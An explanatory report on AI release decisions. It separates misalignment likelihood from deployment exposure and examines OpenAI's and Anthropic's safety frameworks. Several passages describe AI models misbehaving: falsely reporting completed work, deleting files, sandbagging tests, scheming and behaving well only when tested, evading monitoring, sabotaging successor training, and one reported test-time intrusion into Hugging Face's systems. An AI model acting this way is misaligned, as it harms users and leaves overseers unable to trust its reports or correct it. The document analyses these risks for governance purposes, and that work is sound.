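# Misalignment likelihood and deployment exposure in AI release decisions

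## Hazard and exposure, the terms and the arithmetic

After training a model, an AI company has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what access to other people's computers and data. The largest developers have published rules for this decision, which they call safety frameworks. They also usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have added their own requirements.

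Much of this rule-making concerns misuse, in which a person uses a model for a harmful purpose. A misaligned action, by contrast, is one that a model takes against what its developer and user intended or authorised. For example, a coding assistant might delete a database that its user told it to leave alone, or report that it ran a test when it did not.

The harm from such actions depends partly on how often a model takes them when it has the chance, and partly on how many chances it gets and what it can access each time. Other fields have for decades called these two quantities hazard and exposure. A company can make each new model misbehave less often and still see more incidents, because more people use the new model, on longer tasks, with fewer checks. It can also hold back a model that misbehaves often but would have had little opportunity to hurt anyone.

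### Hazard and risk in other fields

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers argue that their systems are safe, follows safety engineering in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and a risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. This definition of risk matches that in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international product safety standards.

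Cancer classification illustrates the difference. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, publishes monographs that grade substances and occupations by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. The preamble to the series (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. The monographs grade only the hazard, though the series had "risks" in its title until 2019, when IARC changed the word to "hazards".

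In July 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", the third highest of its four levels. *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC and JECFA, 2023) announced this classification together with the findings of JECFA, a separate United Nations committee that assesses the risk of food additives. JECFA saw no reason to change the acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 70 kilograms, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, or about 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink. The two findings are compatible because IARC assessed whether aspartame can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assessed whether it is likely to at the doses people take. IARC's *Monographs Q&A* warns that two agents with the same classification may carry very different risks, depending on factors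 such as the type and extent of exposure.

IARC gives two reasons for naming a hazard even when the risk looks low. Exposure may be widespread at low levels, and for many populations nobody knows the level. An AI developer is in a similar position on release day, when it knows a good deal about the model but much less about what a few hundred million people will ask it to do.

### Capability, propensity and exposure

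A model's hazard, the harm it could do by its nature, has two components. Capability is what the model can do when testers draw out its best performance. Propensity is how likely it is to take a certain kind of action in a given situation when nothing forces it to. A model that can write working malware but almost never does so unasked has high capability and low propensity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make the same distinction and judge current methods of evaluating either one unreliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses propensity in relation to the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and describes it as how often and why systems use the capabilities that would undermine that control.

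Neither capability nor propensity can substitute for the other. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that more capability always helps with a task, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a model might be offered a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless model takes the 1% chance, worth $5 on average, and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both miss the even chance of $30, worth $15 on average. Across six families of language models, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The propensities tested were mild (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge), so the result supports measuring both but does not show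 that anyone can yet measure a tendency to sabotage.

Hazard includes a model's capability even when the model is well behaved. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to treating "aligned" and "safe" as synonyms, because a system can hurt people while doing exactly what its designers intended.

Exposure is how much opportunity for harm a deployment gives a model. It has three parts:

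- **Reach**: how many people use the model and how often.
- **Permissions**: the tools, accounts, data and networks the model may use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI speaks of "affordances".
- **Autonomy**: how long and how far the model acts without a person checking.

These vary separately. A chatbot that answers questions for a hundred million people has enormous reach and next to no permissions. An agent that works through the night on one firm's servers has a reach of one customer, and could still wipe out that customer's records. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release, often looks more like the agent than the chatbot, so an unreleased model is not an unexposed one. (Some writers on risk use the word differently. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) exposure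 means the people or things that a hazard might affect. In the discussion of AI releases the sense is closer to a toxicologist's dose.)

### Why misalignment likelihood is a rate

Misalignment likelihood is the chance of a misaligned action per opportunity, such as per task or per conversation. A likelihood without a stated unit isn't useful, because over enough tasks almost any chance above zero becomes a near certainty.

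Older industries set risk limits per unit of exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A task is a less uniform unit than a flight-hour, since a one-line question and a week of programming can each count as one. Comparing per-task rates between models that do different work can therefore mislead badly.

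Small rates are also easy to underestimate. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data indicating that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The percentage describes the users, not any fault in the model, but it illustrates how many people a small rate can represent when a system is so widely used.

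### The formula and an invented example

The two quantities combine by ordinary expected-value arithmetic:

> expected harmful events = the sum, over all settings, of (opportunities × chance of a misaligned action in that setting × chance that nothing stops it)

A setting is a kind of use, such as customer chat or programming with permission to change a live system. Multiplying each setting's term by the average severity of an event there, before adding the terms together, gives the amount of harm rather than the number of events. Safeguards are measures that make harmful actions rarer, stop them or limit their effect. They can act on any of the factors except the number of opportunities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent and the risk after them residual.

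Each part of the calculation has a precedent. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and the sum over settings follows that scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scoring system that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, so that a hazard people can easily detect scores lower. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period and concludes that a model in isolation has no fixed level of risk.

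Take two invented models, and suppose for the moment that nothing stops a misaligned action once it starts.

| | Tasks | Chance of a misaligned action per task | Expected misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Model B | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

Model B misbehaves at a tenth of Model A's rate but produces a hundred times as many misaligned actions in total. A safeguard that caught 99 of every 100 of B's misaligned actions would bring its total down to A's. Without the safeguard, the two models would still do equal harm if A's permissions were so wide that each of its errors did a hundred times as much damage as one of B's. Which model is safer therefore depends partly on how each is deployed.

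The invented figures also show why the sum runs over settings. Suppose that nine million of Model B's tasks are chats, with one misaligned action in 100,000, and one million are agent tasks, with 91 in 100,000. The expected number of misaligned actions is 90 from chats and 910 from agent tasks, which gives the same total of 1,000 and the same average of one in 10,000. If customers' habits change so that half of the ten million tasks are agent tasks, the expected total rises to 4,600. The average rate more than quadruples even though nobody has retrained the model.

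Hazard and exposure therefore do not separate cleanly into two factors. Reach mainly sets the number of opportunities. Permissions raise the severity and make some misaligned actions possible in the first place. Autonomy adds decisions to each task and removes moments when a person might step in. A single published "misalignment rate" is an average over the situations the testers chose, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make this criticism of the summary scores now used for propensities. Khlaaf goes further, arguing that assessing risk is intractable for a general-purpose model without defined operating conditions because there are too many possible applications to list. This objection is stronger against anyone who wants one number for all uses than against a company that already runs a similar model and can see where the tasks come from.

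### The chance of at least one event

For grave actions the expected number matters less than whether the thing happens at all. If the chance of a misaligned action in one task is p, the chance that a task passes without one is 1 − p, and the chance that n tasks in a row do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This comes to more than 99.99% for Model A and practical certainty for Model B, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The formula is more useful for rarer actions. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% over 10,000 tasks and above 99.99% over 10 million. A pre-release test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of catching the behaviour.

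This arithmetic assumes that every task has the same odds of failure and that failures are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Worn machine parts come close to meeting these assumptions, but software does not, and every copy of an AI model shares the same faults. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, because a design fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and that techniques built for random hardware failures therefore suit AI systems poorly.

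Dependence between tasks doesn't change the expected number of disasters, but it can change the chance of having any and how many to expect if any occur. Suppose, in another invented example, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden fault that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, and that without the fault it never causes one. The average rate is still one in a million per task, and the expected number over 10 million tasks is still 10. But the chance of at least one disaster falls from near certainty to about 1%, and if the fault is there, about a thousand disasters follow. The harm then depends largely on whether someone notices the early ones and withdraws the model.

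### How the distinction entered AI release decisions

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example of a staged release. In February the company published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It held back the others because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave four outside institutions access for research. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people had discussed misuse but had taken no significant steps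 towards it. They acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe.

OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it managed the hazard by releasing models to the public in stages, each more capable than the last. Between releases, it observed what people did with the weaker model. It had little control over exposure once a version was out, since anyone could copy it.

Four years later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has the propensity to apply them harmfully. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the paper's vocabulary is still in use. The paper described deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world, and advised developers to widen that exposure gradually as evidence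 of safety accumulates. Unlike in the GPT-2 release, the model stays the same while access to it grows. An appendix lists what a developer can adjust, including scale (how many users, how many agents at once), tool use (web browsing, code execution, control of robots) and autonomy (how long a chain of actions the model may take). The list covers reach, permissions and autonomy under slightly different names.

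The same paper also offered a rule of thumb that does not require an estimate of propensity. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. The reason is partly caution and partly that Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests. One convincing success is enough to show that a model can do something, but testers who want to show that it will not do it need assurance across a very wide range of situations, including ones they have not thought of. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of how it would act with a real chance to prevent it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds to the difficulty because a model may behave well only for the test. Restricting exposure also has limits.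 Shevlane and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose extreme risk even in a small, restricted deployment.

By 2024 three companies had published frameworks built around capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues compared these with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might, for example, prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled but advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, using risk estimates to help set them.

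Their argument is that risk is hard to measure. There is little data on past incidents, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also scattered, since companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about would-be attackers. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. They acknowledge, however, that a framework that ignores likelihood leaves out a key component of risk, and may be too restrictive where other factors would have prevented the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reached much the same position the following year. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that capability thresholds are popular because they are easier to measure than risk, and concedes that on their own they may miss how people use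 a system after deployment.

The measurement argument is persuasive for a terrorist attack that has never happened, but weaker for everyday misaligned actions, which a developer with millions of logged tasks can count. Before release, the developer can also estimate how often a new model would misbehave in similar use by replaying past real tasks with it, a method called deployment simulation.

The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 allowed them to base thresholds on deployment contexts as well as capability. One way to do this is to set a usage threshold, a level of reliance, access or autonomy at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Another is to periodically assess the risks of all models in use, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. But capability has remained the usual trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that thresholds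 in company frameworks were still largely qualitative or based on capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and account for the conditions of release. For AI that automates AI research, it proposes a threshold based on how much AI progress speeds up.

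## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document the company first published in December 2023. It took effect in April 2025 and still governed OpenAI's releases in November 2026. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

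OpenAI decides whether to release a model in two stages. It first tests whether the model is capable enough to contribute to severe harm. If so, it judges whether safeguards make that harm unlikely enough in the planned deployment. OpenAI considers propensity and exposure almost entirely in the second stage.

### From capability test to release

The framework has three "tracked categories" of capability. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical threshold opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

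| Category | High | Critical | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
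| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
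| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

The decision then runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model, with scores set in advance that would indicate a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
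2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
3. For a model at High or above, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
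4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework says OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had.

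The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it.

### What the first stage leaves out

The tests are meant to find the most an attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and, where necessary, a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model that refuses every dangerous request from the public can still count as High, because OpenAI does not take refusals or plans for a limited release into account at this stage.

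The first version of the framework separated capabilities from safeguards less clearly. It called for rerunning the capability tests with safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI now describes as flawed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, explains the flaw in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks for something dangerous, but a determined user can find a way around them, so a low score on the second run could conceal a capability the model still had. He considers the new structure clearer.

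### Safeguards against a misaligned model

In the second stage OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate sources of harm. For misaligned models, the framework lists five claims that the company could try to establish. They act on different parts of the risk:

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | Capability |
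| Value alignment | The model avoids harmful actions in new situations, even without instructions | Propensity |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, including vague ones, and these rule out severe harm | Propensity |
| Reliable and robust system oversight | People or other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them | The chance that something stops the action; also autonomy, where a person must approve each step |
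| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to do the harm | Permissions |

None of the five restricts a model's reach. OpenAI does list ways to restrict it among its safeguards against malicious users, including identity checks, rate limits and gradual release to wider groups.

OpenAI requires "one or more" of these claims to adequately address each plausible known route to severe harm. A model with worrying propensities could therefore pass because it works in a tightly sealed environment, and a model with wide permissions could pass on evidence of good behaviour alone. This is mathematically reasonable because the expected number of harmful events is a product, so making any one factor small enough makes the product small. But the framework sets no threshold for "small enough", requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

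Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the framework commits OpenAI to very little because it doesn't state a level of assurance. He welcomes its attention to misalignment inside the company, which the first version covered in one sentence. He also thinks oversight and restricted access could work if OpenAI supplied the details. He is far more worried about the two alignment claims, which rest on propensity.

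OpenAI's proposed evidence for those two claims includes adversarial testing, large-scale use in realistic settings and an absence of serious failures in past deployments. Stein-Perlman argues that such evidence cannot rule out scheming, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other aims. A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. His objection applies much less to common faults, such as false reports of completed work, because testers can count them.

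Stein-Perlman also points out that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework mentions another possible trigger, "long-range autonomy", which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. A model with this ability and a High capability in any tracked category might need a safeguards report on misalignment. But OpenAI puts long-range autonomy among its "research categories", for which the framework lists only potential responses, and he found it unclear whether the company would measure it.

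### Two triggers that depend on exposure

Deployment exposure helps trigger the framework's requirements in two places. One is the rule that a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The rule combines a capability threshold with a usage threshold, though OpenAI gives no figure for "large-scale".

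The rule does not address external deployment, although a misaligned model could also damage a customer's systems. OpenAI has since gone beyond the rule in practice. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its first Critical model, states that misaligned actions are a danger in both internal development and external deployment.

The other trigger is a "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model. The framework's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune a model (train it further), releasing its weights so that anyone can run it, and adding significant new features. New features could include wider permissions or longer unsupervised work, as in OpenAI's later product Dots. The examples do not include growth in the number of users. If a change in deployment conditions means the old reports no longer reasonably apply, OpenAI must repeat the procedure.

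The framework covers a changed deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. For example, if OpenAI gave a model well below the High capability threshold access to ten million people's email accounts, the number of accounts would not bring the model under the framework unless the access also enabled it to do something at the High level.

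### The case for testing capability first

Capability limits how much harm a model can do. A model that cannot help make a biological weapon will not do so, however badly it behaves and however many people use it. Until 2025 OpenAI relied on this argument, confident that its models were safe to deploy in the tracked areas because of their limitations. A company can also test capability before release, whereas exposure keeps changing afterwards, and the company may lose control of it altogether if someone steals the weights.

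Propensity is a less secure basis for a first test than capability because, as Shevlane and colleagues argued, it is harder to show that a model won't do something than that it can. A false alarm also has limited consequences, since OpenAI must add safeguards to a model rated High but isn't barred from releasing it.

However, the reliability of this bound depends on the quality of the test. OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may later draw out more. Stein-Perlman replies that such tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI should add a safety margin to its results. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. Its capability score then depends on its propensity, so the first stage no longer avoids the problem that makes propensity hard to measure. The framework's answer is either to find a way of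 testing that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a conservatively high score.

Underestimating a model's capabilities can also lead a developer to leave out a safeguard. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

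### Harm below the thresholds

A model below every threshold can still do great harm if enough people use it or if it has wide permissions. Suppose a model destroys a customer's files in one of every 10,000 tasks, and each loss costs $1,000. Over 10 billion tasks, that is a million incidents and $1 billion in damage. Deleting files takes no special skill in hacking, biology or AI research, so the problem would not cross any of OpenAI's thresholds. Even if the total rose to hundreds of billions of dollars, the risk might not qualify for tracking, because people could notice and fix the fault before the losses accumulated.

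The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In the second version, OpenAI moved persuasion outside the thresholds, arguing that it does not fit the criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI. The number of users matters a great deal because a model that influences each user only slightly could still shift opinion across a population.

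OpenAI defends the framework as one part of its safety work and says that other parts deal with lesser harms. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It also tests for misaligned behaviour before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on alignment, which includes a deployment simulation, but this is separate from the chapter on preparedness. The Preparedness Framework has no rule under which a bad result in the alignment chapter would, by itself, block the release of a model below High, so the decision to release such a model rests on the company's judgement.

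### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers a wider range of harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. Because the losses must come from one incident, a million separate losses of $1,000 would not meet this threshold.

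The document sorts models into tiers in three risk categories: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The upper two tiers for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. Harmful manipulation is a fourth category, but OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

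The framework defines its loss-of-control tiers by how well a model performs complex work without help and whether it can evade monitoring. A model in the second tier, for instance, can hide software flaws that survive expert review. The tiers don't measure how often a model actually disobeys, so a model that ignored its instructions every day could remain in the lowest tier if it lacked these capabilities.

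Exposure is more prominent in the rest of the document. OpenAI commits to considering the scale and probability of harm when it judges the remaining risk, and to matching its safeguards to how it releases a model. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For a model covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI will update its risk report if the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk. This covers growth in use, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention.

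OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It regards an update as unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model that had gained many users but no new abilities could therefore pass this check, and OpenAI would have to notice the increased risk some other way.

### The promised revision

The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the company found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the company needed a broader approach and promised to revise the framework to better reflect what future models can do and "the environments in which they operate".

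The same post describes new rules that already work this way. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The requirement depends on both capability and permissions, and it applies long before release. Previously, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and left some other work with tools unmonitored.

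The revision does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model on 3 September under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three tracked categories against the High and Critical thresholds before it turns to safeguards. OpenAI also favours this approach in law, and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out its request to Congress for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules.

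## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. For more than two years, capability tests determined which safeguards a model needed, much as they still do under OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version has a threshold that depends partly on how an organisation uses a model, and it requires regular reports on the risk from Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. But it also turned many of the old conditions for release into plans and recommendations.

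### Safety levels and their triggers

The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level combined a deployment standard, mainly against misuse, with a security standard against theft of the model's weights. The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had two capability thresholds for automated AI research and two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

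Deployment exposure mattered only once a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. From October 2024, such a model had to withstand intensive attacks by testers before Anthropic could offer it to the general public. For its own staff and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead.

The policy dealt with misalignment mainly through a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do everything a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does. For a model at this level, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. The company was concerned about the AI carrying out sabotage inside the company. The threshold measured only whether a model could do the researcher's job, but a model's opportunity for sabotage depends on the work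 and access that staff give it.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Later that month, in its first *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), it said it was using the model for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. The old policy required no affirmative case for this model, however much of the company's work it did.

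Anthropic published an assessment of the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It had already done a trial assessment of the models in use in the summer of 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented that assessment and noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly for misuse.

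### A threshold that depends on use

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and four revisions followed by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a four-row table whose first column is headed "Capability or usage threshold". The thresholds in the two rows on chemical and biological weapons depend on capability alone.

The row on automated research applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The second test depends partly on use, since a model speeds up research only if researchers use it.

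Exposure is most explicit in the row on "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings":

| Part of the row | Role | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People rely heavily on the systems | Threshold | Exposure, chiefly reach within an organisation |
| The systems have extensive access to sensitive assets | Threshold | Permissions |
| They have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge | Threshold | Capability |
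| The developer divides up and restricts access, and reviews code | Recommended safeguard | Permissions, and the chance that something stops a harmful action |
| The developer monitors or restricts what the models do internally | Recommended safeguard | Exposure, and the chance that something stops a harmful action |
| Tests show that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage | Recommended evidence | Capability |
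| Evidence shows that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users | Recommended evidence | Propensity |

The threshold is met only if all three conditions hold and together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The threshold may later apply to systems used in government as well.

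The threshold is met if the systems could commit the sabotage "if directed toward this goal", whether that direction is deliberate or not. It does not depend on propensity, so Anthropic can decide whether the row applies without first estimating how often the model misbehaves. This follows the advice of Shevlane and colleagues to assume misalignment when judging how dangerous a model is. Evidence of good behaviour becomes useful only afterwards, as part of the argument that the systems are safe.

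A model can cross this threshold without retraining if staff give it more work and wider access. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wider permissions matter only if they could bring a model to a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Anthropic gives no figures for "highly relied on" or "extensive access", so an outsider who knew exactly what a model did at the company could still disagree with Anthropic about whether it had crossed the threshold.

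### What Anthropic has committed to do

The table's other two columns separate Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For misaligned systems, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry "make a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out the sabotage in question. While the risk is only plausible, this argument can be simple and rest mostly on the models' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would need some mix of the safeguards and evidence in the table above.

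Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its own plan for the row is to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. Crossing the usage threshold therefore commits Anthropic to disclose this information but doesn't oblige it to stop.

Some firmer commitments remain. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive together judge whether each Risk Report is adequate and what it means for deployment. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the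 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
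- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own models match the competitors' overall reduction of risk.

Neither commitment refers to how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, so a bad alignment test result could still delay a release, but the decision would be a matter of judgement.

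The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that this could make the world less safe. If careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also says that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so the new policy calls for arguments instead of the controls listed in the old one.

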